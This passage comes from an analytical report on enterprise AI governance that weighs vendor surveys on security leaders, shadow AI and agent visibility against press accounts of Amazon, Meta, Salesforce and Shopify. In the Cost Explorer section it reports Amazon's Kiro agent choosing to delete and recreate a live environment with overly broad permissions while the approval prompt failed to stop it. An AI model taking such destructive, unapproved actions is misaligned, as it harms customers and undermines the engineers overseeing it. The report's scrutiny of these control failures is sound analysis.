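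*Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, covers 306 CISOs and other senior security staff in six countries. The research firm Apprize360 completed the survey in June 2026. Only 31% of respondents felt fully aligned with their top executives and board on how much AI risk was acceptable, though people who agreed with their board on most things would not count as fully aligned. Okta highlights the American figure of 12%, but the United States supplied only 14% of the sample, or about 43 people, so the 12% represents about five respondents.

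In BCG's AI Radar, the share of executives who put data privacy and cybersecurity among their top three concerns about AI fell by 12 points to 53% over a year, and the share who named a lack of control over AI decisions fell by 7 points to 41%. Executives may still worry about security as much as before and worry more about other things, because each person could pick only three concerns, so a rise in one forces a fall in another. Over the same year, the environment, geopolitical instability and technical failure gained a combined 24 points, enough to offset the losses.

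### Whether security teams are slowing agents down

*New Apono Report Reveals 98% of Cybersecurity Leaders Are Slowing Agentic AI* (Avner, 2026) presents a December 2025 survey of 250 senior cybersecurity professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees. Apono sells tools for granting and withdrawing access to systems. Of the respondents, 98% said that security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of agent projects.

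The 98% combines very different outcomes. Of the respondents, 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, which could mean one more questionnaire for the vendor, and 21% reported significant delays or a reduced scope. Only a reduced scope clearly changes what an agent can do, because a delayed agent may still go live with the same access.

Apono's results and TrendAI's can therefore both be true, even of a single project. Suppose the retailer's reviewers ask for a limit in the payment system and delay the refund agent for two weeks, but the chief operating officer then approves the launch without the limit. The CISO could truthfully tell Apono that security concerns had slowed a deployment. The chief operating officer could tell TrendAI that he had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, and the head of IT could tell Illumio that the company had deployed before the right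 safeguards were in place. To find out whether safety controls work, a pollster would have to ask what the agent was allowed to do once it launched.

WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) suggests that serious delays affect a minority. WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring AI use, drew on a Harris Poll survey of 300 senior American executives in May 2026, 100 of them in top executive posts and 200 of them vice presidents. Asked whether governance constrained their use of AI, 18% called it a significant bottleneck for deployment. That is close to the 21% of Apono's respondents who reported significant delays or reduced scope. The samples differ in country and job, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes the 98% look much less dramatic.

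Most business decision-makers who wanted faster AI approvals in one survey also wanted more effective controls. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026) attributes the survey to Avanade, a technology consultancy. Of the respondents, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also said that the way their company approves, monitors and controls AI needed to be more effective. About 79% of all respondents (91% of 87%) therefore wanted both.

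Pogorelec concludes that people who want to shorten the sign-off do not trust it. They may also have noticed that a review can be both slow and bad. In the queue example, extra reviewers cut the wait and stopped teams from skipping the review, so it is consistent to ask for both speed and control. Avanade's respondents did not seem reckless either, since 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. However, it is easier to tell a pollster that governance matters than to miss a launch date for it.

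Sources differ on who is accountable for AI risk. According to Avner, accountability for AI-related cyber risk remains concentrated with CISOs and their teams. In WitnessAI's survey, however, 30% of respondents named the chief information officer as the person mainly responsible for managing AI risk, and only 15% named the CISO. Among vice presidents, 20% said several roles shared the responsibility, compared with 4% of top executives. The answers partly reflect who was asked, since security staff naturally notice the risks they have to handle themselves, and they don't establish a CISO's legal liability.

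A sponsor has less reason to take care if she thinks somebody else will answer for a leak. Kelly (2026), in *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*, reports some movement towards naming a responsible person. In a KPMG survey, 64% of British companies placed accountability for AI decisions with a top executive or higher, compared with 54% elsewhere. That accountability can cover missed returns as well as breaches, so it could either strengthen or weaken safety controls.

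### Employees and unapproved tools

Okta also paid for a survey that asked executives and employees some of the same questions. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports on Apprize360's online survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026. Most of the executives had authority over IT, security, data or engineering. The knowledge workers were in fields such as sales, customer service, marketing and accounting.

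Asked how clear and accessible their organization's AI usage policies were, 65% of executives said they were very clear, compared with 43% of workers. Okta says the other 57% of workers found the policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Because the two worker figures add up to 100%, the 57% seems to include everyone who did not choose the top answer, perhaps including people who thought the policy was fairly clear. Okta does not describe matching executives with their own staff, so the 22-point gap compares executives in general with workers in general. Still, differences between the companies where each group worked are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

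Apprize360 then asked 492 workers whether they had ever used AI tools for their jobs that IT or security staff had not explicitly approved. Of these, 52% said yes, and 24% did so regularly. The 24% is more informative, because the 52% includes anyone who tried a chatbot once or used a tool that nobody had banned or approved. All the workers surveyed had used AI in the previous three months, so the share among all employees is probably lower.

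The question does not separate chatbots from agents. A worker who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot takes a smaller risk than one who connects an agent to the company's mailbox, though both may count as shadow AI. Okta found that 16% of workers had given an AI tool login details or passwords in the previous six months, which could let an agent act in their name.

When Apprize360 asked why people used unapproved tools, the most common reasons were that it was easier to use their own accounts (80%) and that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). A slow or difficult approval process came third at 57%, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6% had not known they needed approval.

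These answers fit several of the models. The wait for review may have made skipping it attractive to the 57%, as in the queue example. The 78% look more like Vaughan's engineers, because once a whole team uses a tool, nobody feels that they are breaking a rule. If so, faster reviews would reduce unapproved use but leave a good deal of it in place. People also tend to give pollsters the most respectable reason for breaking a rule, and a slow process is a more respectable reason than not bothering. The published reasons do not include a manager's deadline or a usage target, so the survey cannot show how much of this behaviour starts with pressure from management.

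In the United States 67% of workers had used unapproved tools, compared with 31% in France and 32% in Germany. If the workers were spread across countries in the same proportions as the whole sample, only about 50 of them were French, but a gap of 36 points is still too wide to be due to chance. French workplaces might be stricter, or French workers might be more reluctant to admit to breaking rules.

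Many leaders seem to know that employees use unapproved AI tools and to tolerate it. In Dataiku's survey, 96% of chief executives thought that employees were using generative AI without approval. Okta treats executives as unaware of this use because 90% were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, but an executive may know that staff use unapproved tools and believe that IT can see them doing it.

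Some employees also understand the risk. In Avanade's poll, a mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company reported uploading company information to an AI app and understanding the security implications, but said that "blocking access doesn't work". But in Okta's survey of security executives, blocking access was the most common response to shadow AI, at 35%, while 29% brought the tool under the company's controls.

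It is still unclear whether senior staff use unapproved tools more than junior staff. Okta published its figure for workers only. WitnessAI asked executives where unsanctioned use was most common, and 47% named IT and infrastructure, 34% sales and 33% marketing. These answers compare departments, not seniority levels, and rely on executives' accounts of other people's behaviour. IT staff may try more tools than anyone else, or may be easier for a technology executive to observe.

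The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned AI agents. This wide range covers both a company with one forgotten experiment and a company with an agent in every team.

### How much companies can see

Several surveys asked whether companies could identify all the agents they were running, or at least follow what their AI was doing.

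| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, March 2026 | Executives | Confident in visibility into AI tools | 90% |
| Illumio, in Zorz | IT and security decision-makers | Visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% |
| WitnessAI | Top executives | Full confidence in visibility into AI with access to company data | 68% |
| Illumio, in Zorz | IT and security decision-makers | Able to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
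| Okta, June 2026 | Security executives | Confident they can identify all agents | 47% |
| WitnessAI | Vice presidents | Full confidence in visibility into AI with access to company data | 46% |

The same people answered both Illumio questions, and the result was 35 points lower for the more specific one. A board that asks its CISO "Do we have visibility?" is therefore likely to get a yes that means little. The CISO would find it harder to say yes out of politeness if asked, "Can you list every agent with access to the payment system?"

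Top executives were also 22 points more confident than vice presidents when WitnessAI asked them the same question. With 100 people in one group and 200 in the other, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. One explanation is Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which doubts get lost on the way up the hierarchy. WitnessAI's chief executive, Rick Caccia, gives the simpler explanation that executives hear the CISO list the security products the company has bought and conclude that the risk is covered.

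IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports on a survey by the data security company Rubrik, in which only 23% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders claimed full visibility into their agents. Rubrik's researchers thought even that figure was probably too high. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security vendor. In it, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed (least privilege), but only 33% had done the work to ensure this, so at least 61% were confident without having done that work.

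Every other survey in this area is less reliable if respondents cannot see all of their agents, because they cannot know how many were launched without approval or how often an agent did something it shouldn't. Illumio found that 26% of organisations had seen an AI agent or tool connect to systems without security approval. The true share could be higher, and the companies with the worst monitoring would be the least likely to report it.

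### An official survey for comparison

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) comes from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has no security products to sell. It uses data collected between August and December 2025. According to a summary for companies in Northern Ireland, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI. Only 24% of those, or about one in thirteen of all British businesses, had cyber security measures in place to manage the risks.

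Some commercial figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports research by ServiceNow, a software company, on incidents over the previous year. If fewer than a third of British businesses were considering AI in late 2025, 88% of them cannot have had a security incident with an agent by October 2026, however quickly adoption grew. KPMG's finding that 35% of British organisations had "significant adoption" of agents is hard to reconcile with the official figures for the same reason.

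The results probably differ because the surveys covered different kinds of company. Most businesses in Britain are very small. techUK's *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025 2026* notes that almost half of businesses told the government that AI was not currently relevant to them, while medium-sized and large ones were more likely to be adopting it. ServiceNow and KPMG sell to large organisations and would have little reason to poll very small ones. Their results may describe big companies reasonably well, but a headline about "UK firms" implies that they apply to small companies too.

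The official survey's figure for companies with safeguards, 24%, is lower than the figures from vendors' surveys. In TrendAI's survey, 38% of organisations said they had comprehensive AI policies, and in WitnessAI's, 55% of vice presidents said their company had formal, enforced AI governance. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that vendors exaggerate how few companies have safeguards. Company size could explain the whole difference, because large companies have more staff to write policies. The government also counted businesses that were only considering AI and so had no AI systems to safeguard yet.

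The official survey is of little use for checking claims about pressure, because its main AI findings concern adoption and precautions. Its greatest advantage is that the government publishes the full questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, so anyone can see exactly what people were asked. For most of the commercial surveys, the public has only a press release that paraphrases the question and gives the share of respondents who chose the most striking answer.

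### Sponsors, samples and the missing link to harm

A survey's sponsor can shape the results without inventing numbers, because it chooses the questions. Apono found that security leaders were slowing agents down because controls were lacking. *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026) recommends temporary access for each task, which Apono sells. Okta advises companies to manage every agent as an identity, and links to its own products for doing so. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), but the security vendor Zenity commissioned it.

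Consultancies have the opposite interest to security vendors. Avanade's survey found that 79% of respondents in Asia and the Pacific thought too much AI investment went into incremental improvements, and BCG urges chief executives to act decisively. Someone who read only the security vendors would think companies were moving much too fast, while the consultancies alone might make them seem too timid. Results that don't serve the sponsor's interests are more persuasive. For example, WitnessAI sells governance software, yet it published the finding that governance bottlenecks were the most common single reason for disappointing returns on AI (chosen by only 17%).

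The samples are another weakness. Market research firms usually recruit business respondents from panels, which are pools of people who have agreed to answer surveys, often for a fee. A margin of error assumes a random sample, and nobody knows how CISOs who join panels differ from those who don't. Job categories can also be too broad. "IT and business decision-maker" covers both the sponsor of an agent and the person who tries to stop it, who probably experience pressure very differently.

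Incident counts also combine different kinds of events. Illumio found that 76% of organisations had an AI-related security issue or warning sign, but that figure includes the 35% in which AI recommended something that would have created a risk if followed. Where a person read such a recommendation and rejected it, the control worked. In WitnessAI's survey, 86% of respondents had investigated at least one AI-related incident in the past year, but counting investigations makes companies that don't investigate incidents look safer.

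None of these surveys connects pressure to measured harm. Avanade's comes closest, finding that 46% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. Without the same figure for companies that went slowly, this doesn't show whether speed made any difference.

In Okta's survey of security executives, 61% of organisations with the least mature controls for agents put innovation ahead of security, compared with 48% overall, and 25% had extensive shadow AI, compared with 13% overall. These differences are consistent with pressure for results weakening controls, but also with companies being too new to agents to have controls or the experience to worry about them. The executives rated their own organisations, and Okta defined the lowest level as having no formal policies or controls for agents, so unapproved tools were likely to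 be common there.

Pollsters would learn more by asking each company about the last agent it launched than by asking about general feelings. They could ask whether security staff objected, who made the final decision, which safeguards were missing at launch, and what went wrong in the next six months. Companies that require signed risk acceptances, as GitLab does, could answer much of this from their files. If leaders just ignored an objection, there would be no file, and pollsters would have to rely on the memory of whoever raised it.

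## Reported cases of AI usage targets and failed safeguards

The surveys rarely covered what an agent had permission to do when something went wrong. Leaked documents and interviews with staff provide some of this information for a few companies, of which Amazon is the best documented. It set a target for AI use, had outages that some employees linked to AI tools, added checks on software changes, and later told staff to stop chasing usage figures. Much of this comes from the Financial Times, Business Insider and CNBC, which relied on internal documents and unnamed employees. Amazon disputes important parts of it.

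### Amazon's target for AI use

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, in July 2025. Amazon's leaders then set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That goal could refer to Kiro alone, but HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* describes a target of more than 80% of developers using any kind of AI each week.

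Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to want its own programmers to use it. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports on a memo in which two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, told staff, "To make these experiences truly exceptional, we need your help." Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* recounts that the memo also limited the use of Claude Code, a rival tool from Anthropic. This restriction may have had more to do with competition than with security. Amazon later opened rival tools to its engineers, and a spokesperson said 83% of them were relying on Kiro.

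Amazon says it neither requires teams to use AI nor treats usage as a measure of performance, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. That is compatible with a workforce-wide target that no individual has to meet. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, cites workers who told the Financial Times they worried that managers were watching the figures anyway, and one who felt "so much pressure" to use the tools. Employees who think their managers are tracking their usage will behave much as if it counted in their performance reviews.

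Amazon needed returns on AI. It projected $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $131 billion in 2025, and much of the increase was for AI. It is unclear whether the board or investors had any part in the 80% target.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, customers in one region of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking bills from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make changes, and it concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called such outages "small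 but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had been working with a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with commands typed by hand. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems.

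Whether this was user error or AI error, the agent had more access than it should have had, which is a failure of least privilege. The distinction matters a great deal to a company that sells Kiro, but less for judging the controls. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, though an engineer working by hand might have hesitated.

Amazon's explanation leaves out what happened to a second control, the approval prompt. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Broad permissions don't explain why nobody stopped the deletion at the prompt. The engineer might have switched the prompts off, approved the deletion without reading the request, or read it and thought the deletion was a good idea. The senior employee's remark about a lack of human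 intervention fits the first two possibilities better than the third.

Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which implies that at least some engineers could get in without it before December. This inference relies on Amazon's own statement and not on anonymous sources.

Several employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in at least two disruptions in recent months. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The spokesperson did not say what role, if any, an AI tool had played.

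None of these incidents was large by AWS standards. A 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software, disrupted services including Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Ordinary automation can do far more damage than an AI agent if it reaches more important systems.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Details of two are public. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing documents that Business Insider obtained, reports about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and says Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the problem. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3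 million orders, according to the same documents.

According to the documents, someone caused the second outage by deploying a change to live systems without formal documentation and approval. The outage led to more than fifty times as many lost orders as the first, and it is the clearest example in the episode of a bypassed control. But NDTV's account does not connect it with AI or explain why the person skipped the process. The person may have been under pressure to ship quickly, thought the change too small to need approval, or not known that the rule applied.

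On 10 March, Treadwell, who had co-signed the Kiro memo, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages. A briefing document described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely. One version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors and traced the pattern to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions and reported that somebody had removed the reference to GenAI before the meeting. The two versions alone don't show whether the removal was meant to hide an embarrassing finding or correct a mistaken one.

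Treadwell's own note, which CNBC obtained, may be better evidence about the controls. Roytburg reports that Treadwell acknowledged Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI. Amazon had already set the 80% goal by then. If CNBC quoted him fairly, a senior executive was saying that the company had encouraged wide use of the tools before it had finished working out how to use them safely. Most of Illumio's respondents admitted to the same thing in the survey Zorz reported.

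Amazon also published a reply to the retail coverage. It said the outages were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. Only one involved an AI tool, according to the company, and in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims and that AWS was not involved. It conceded that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread more widely than they should have.

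The briefing document and Amazon's reply contradict each other less than they seem to. An engineer who asks an AI tool for advice and then makes the change herself has made an AI-assisted change without deploying any AI-written code. The reply also covers only a few outages in a single week, while the deleted passage described a pattern going back months. It therefore leaves open whether AI-assisted changes had contributed to incidents since the previous summer.

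The wiki incident also differs from the one in December because the tool gave advice and a person acted on it. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread would have helped, whereas limiting the tool's access would not. Amazon's concession suggests that limits on the spread of mistakes were missing or too weak.

### The 90-day reset

Treadwell responded with what the press called a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV, it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to record each change to these systems in an internal documentation and approval tool, have two people review it, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell said the aim was to add "controlled friction" while the company developed longer-lasting safeguards, some based on rules that always give the same answer and others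 on AI agents.

The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both this report and Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists. In its published reply, Amazon stated more broadly that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but it did not mention the reset. If the two-reviewer rule applied to every change on the 335 systems, whether or not AI was used, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still carrying out the reset.

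A second reviewer roughly doubles the reviewing work for each change, and Amazon had fewer people to do it after cutting about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* notes that extra sign-offs add to the load on a much smaller workforce. In the queue model, longer waits make skipping a review more attractive, and according to Amazon's own documents, somebody had skipped the approval process on 5 March. The automated system may therefore have been the most useful part of the reset, provided that it blocked changes that lacked approval, because an engineer in a hurry could not then deploy code without a review.

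The 90-day reset would have ended around 8 June. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* called it a large-scale experiment in bringing human checks back into AI-assisted development. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it kept the two-reviewer rule after the 90 days or whether outages became rarer, so outsiders have learned very little from the reset.

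### What the accounts agree on

Both sides accept that Kiro was in use when Cost Explorer went down, that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that Amazon tightened access to live systems afterwards. They also agree that an AI tool was involved in one of the March retail incidents, and that the company reviewed its outages at the 10 March meeting. The table lists the main disagreements.

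| Subject | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | Engineers let Kiro act without intervention | User error in setting access rights |
| Other incidents in late 2025 | AI tools had a role in at least one more | A second event happened outside AWS |
| AI's role in the retail outages | One of several factors in a pattern since mid-2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, none AI-written code |
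| The 10 March meeting | A mandatory "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |
| Approval of AI-assisted changes | Senior engineers must sign off for junior ones | No new approval rules for engineers using AI |
| Pressure to use AI | An 80% weekly target, closely tracked | No requirement to use AI |

Neither side has shown that the usage target caused any of the failures. None of the reports says that the engineer who chose Kiro in December or the person who skipped the approval process in March was trying to meet a usage target. The timing is also ambiguous. Treadwell's document dated the run of incidents from the third quarter of 2025, before the November memo promoting Kiro. The pressure could have started before the memo, when Kiro launched in July, but so could many other changes at the company.

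There are at least three other explanations. AI tools let engineers produce more code, which can overwhelm reviewers even without a usage target. The job cuts may have removed people who would have caught mistakes. And the access rights may have been too broad for years before an AI agent first exploited them. These can all be true at once. If engineers submit more changes while the number of reviewers falls, the review queue grows, and a usage target would lengthen it further.

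Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant who drew attention to the meeting, told Rogelberg that he objected to "speed for its own sake" and to companies adopting AI merely to use it, but not to deploying AI itself.

### Token counting at Amazon

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were giving AI agents needless tasks to raise their token counts. An internal ranking called KiroRank listed the heaviest users. The practice, nicknamed "tokenmaxxing", is close to a textbook example of Goodhart's law.

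A pointless task mostly wastes money, but it becomes a safety problem when the agent running it has access to live systems. Some of the employees were reportedly using MeshClaw, an in-house agent platform that could start code deployments, sort email and post in Slack. Every unnecessary run gave an agent another chance to misuse that access. The reports do not describe any outage caused by such a run.

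Amazon shut KiroRank down by mid-June. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Treadwell told staff the ranking had started with "good intentions" but led employees to inflate their usage at the company's expense. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he wrote, according to Business Insider, as quoted by HR Brew. Amazon said a group of employees had built the ranking as a trial and that it "was not a formal or approved tool".

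That description also suggests that pressure may not come only from the top. Employees built the ranking, and according to Tech Newsday, many of those who commented on its closure wanted it back. But they built it at a company with an 80% target, where a ranking of heavy users was likely to please managers.

Amazon kept the target but adopted a different measure, "normalised deployments", which, according to HCAMag, tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Employees can't raise it by asking an agent to write programs they will throw away. But unlike those programs, deployed code runs in live systems, where mistakes hurt customers. The new measure gives the company better value for money, but it could put more strain on code review than token counts did.

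In October, Amazon published *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo from its most senior engineers. The memo introduces new guidelines for judging software engineers by their results for customers and the business. It calls token counts and adoption rates "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. But it also says they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and urges engineers who have not yet adopted AI to do so as soon as possible.

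The correlation is weaker support for usage measures than it sounds. The memo attributes part of it to higher productivity on the teams that embraced AI most, but those teams may already have been better. A correlation found when people used AI because it helped them may also disappear once they use it to raise their usage numbers.

The new guidelines did not mean that Amazon was slowing down. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that an AWS team called Velocity Labs took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

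### Meta's leaderboard

At Meta, too, an employee built the leaderboard. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", which covered more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price Munis uses.

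The leaderboard had no official role in performance reviews, but the reviews gave employees a reason to care about it. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026, and in January the company changed its review system to offer the best performers bonuses of up to 200% or more. Tokens are easier to count than impact is to show, so employees who wanted to look committed to AI could point to their token use. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive for it, and he encouraged such spending to continue with "no limit."

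Gergely spoke to several engineers at Meta for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. They described colleagues running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little of value. One said that some serious outages seemed to result from careless AI-generated code, from people who cared more about quantity than quality. This is the most direct claim in any of these cases that usage measures led to failures in live systems, but it is one unnamed engineer's impression, with no dates, list of incidents or comparison with outages that had other causes.

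The leaderboard disappeared within two days of The Information's first report on it. A notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason, and Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it without being asked. Gergely suspected the company had noticed the waste. The removal is therefore poor evidence that Meta had turned against counting tokens, especially since The Information reported that software engineers had a separate official dashboard.

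One long-serving engineer offered Gergely a different explanation, though without direct evidence. More use of AI produces more records of people working with it, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. If so, employees who thought they were gaming the system with apparently pointless usage were doing what the company wanted.

*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI by June. Cost was the main reason companies changed course. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Vincent Gusdorf of the ratings agency Moody's as saying that companies saw the need for care "as bills started to pile in". A finance department can see a bill within weeks, but a weakened control may cause no visible loss for years. Companies that dropped token counts to save money may not have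 dealt with any damage to their controls.

### Spending limits at Salesforce and Shopify

Few reports cover both the pressure to use AI and the state of a particular control. Salesforce, a business software company, comes closest after Amazon, though the evidence is one engineer's account to Gergely. Employees had a desktop widget, updated every 15 minutes, that showed their spending on AI coding tools next to the minimum the company expected. At the time, the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Employees could also look up any colleague's spending, and some aimed for slightly more than the average.

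Salesforce also capped monthly spending at $250 for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor. Employees could exceed these limits by pressing a button, so the limits worked more like reminders. Salesforce then dropped them for some engineering departments to "remove any friction from the development process". Amazon was deliberately adding friction that same spring. The engineer reported no harm from dropping the Salesforce limits, and a spending limit mainly controls costs.

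A jump in spending can also reveal an agent that has gone wrong. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, cuts off an employee's access when spending jumps within a day, and restores it if the employee confirms that the increase was deliberate. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that this had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's own systems. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a failed coding project at Amazon using Claude cost $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. An agent that can spend money unnoticed for months could presumably do other things unnoticed too.

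Shopify had one of the first token leaderboards, in 2025, and Thawar thought it was useful for getting people to try the tools. The company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that employees would stop competing. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would make it embarrassing to use tokens just for show. He was describing his own company's policy, so he had every reason to present it as a success. Still, combining the dashboard with these conversations makes sense, because the dashboard shows unusual usage and a person can then find out the reason for it.

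Goldman Sachs's technology chief said that tracking individual AI usage isn't useful and that he watches how fast the bank's 12,000 engineers move from idea to production, Fortune reported in May 2026. Engineers can't shorten that time with pointless tasks, but they could by cutting short a security review, because that time includes review. Unless the bank also tracks failures or makes the review impossible to skip, its measure could put more pressure on controls than a token count would.

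DORA, a research programme on how companies develop software, concluded that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. It had heard of waste, and of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves so that colleagues would not overtake them. The secrecy DORA heard about concerned successful methods, but if developers also keep quiet about what goes wrong, others will repeat their mistakes.

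There is still a case for usage targets. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's token counting unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't try a new way of working without some incentive. If a company never pushes its staff, it may fall behind, or only its most reckless employees may learn the tools. This argument is stronger for an initial push, like Shopify's, than for a permanent usage minimum.

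### Selection and anonymous sources

Reported cases are not a representative sample of companies or incidents. An outage at Amazon affects millions of people, and the involvement of an AI agent makes it much more newsworthy. A company that set the same usage target and had no trouble would not make the news, and neither would one that deleted a minor internal system and quickly restored it. So even if every detail about Amazon is correct, the case cannot show how often usage targets lead to failures.

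As more people use AI, its involvement in an incident also becomes weaker evidence that it caused the incident. If 80% of developers use AI tools every week, AI will have been used in a large share of software changes, including many that go wrong for unrelated reasons. Showing that AI made outages more likely would require comparing the failure rate of AI-assisted changes with that of other changes to similar systems. Showing that the target made outages more likely would also require comparing teams that felt strong pressure from it with teams that hardly noticed it. Amazon probably has most of the data for the first comparison, since it records its deployments and writes formal reviews of its incidents.

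It is hard to judge what anonymous witnesses could have known. The four people who described the December interruption might have been in the room, or might have read the same internal summary. Some may have had grievances at a time of large job cuts. They also had good reason to withhold their names, because employees who leak can lose their jobs. Others criticised the company more openly. In the *AI Open Letter* from AECJ, a group of Amazon employees who campaign on climate change, more than 1,000 staff ask the chief executive for a more responsible rollout of AI. The letter shows that concern went well beyond a handful of leakers, but it can't be used to confirm what Kiro did in December.

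Amazon stands behind its statements publicly and would be harmed if they proved false, but it chose what to include and sells the tools in question. Even its admissions helped its case, because blaming an engineer's permissions, or systems that let a mistake spread, drew attention away from the AI tools. The admissions are still useful evidence about the controls, since in both explanations Amazon conceded that a limit was missing or too weak.

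Dozens of stories rest on a few sets of documents and perhaps a dozen people, so the number of articles doesn't show how much evidence there is. Engadget and GeekWire both relied on the Financial Times for what happened inside Amazon in December, and NDTV took its figures for the March outages from Business Insider. Disputed details also lose their caveats when they are repeated. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* states as fact that Amazon introduced additional senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies that this rule exists. A CISO looking for an industry precedent would do better to cite the peer review that Amazon confirmed adding after December, because the senior-engineer rule may never have existed.

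## Case studies of review committees and purchasing checks

Press reports about Amazon and Meta mostly cover AI tools that employees were already using. Academic researchers have studied the earlier stage, when a committee or purchasing department decides whether anyone may use a tool. At one financial firm, those decisions took so long that teams stopped waiting for them. At Vercel, a software company, an employee connected an AI tool to a company account, apparently without needing anyone else's approval.

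### FinCo's review committees

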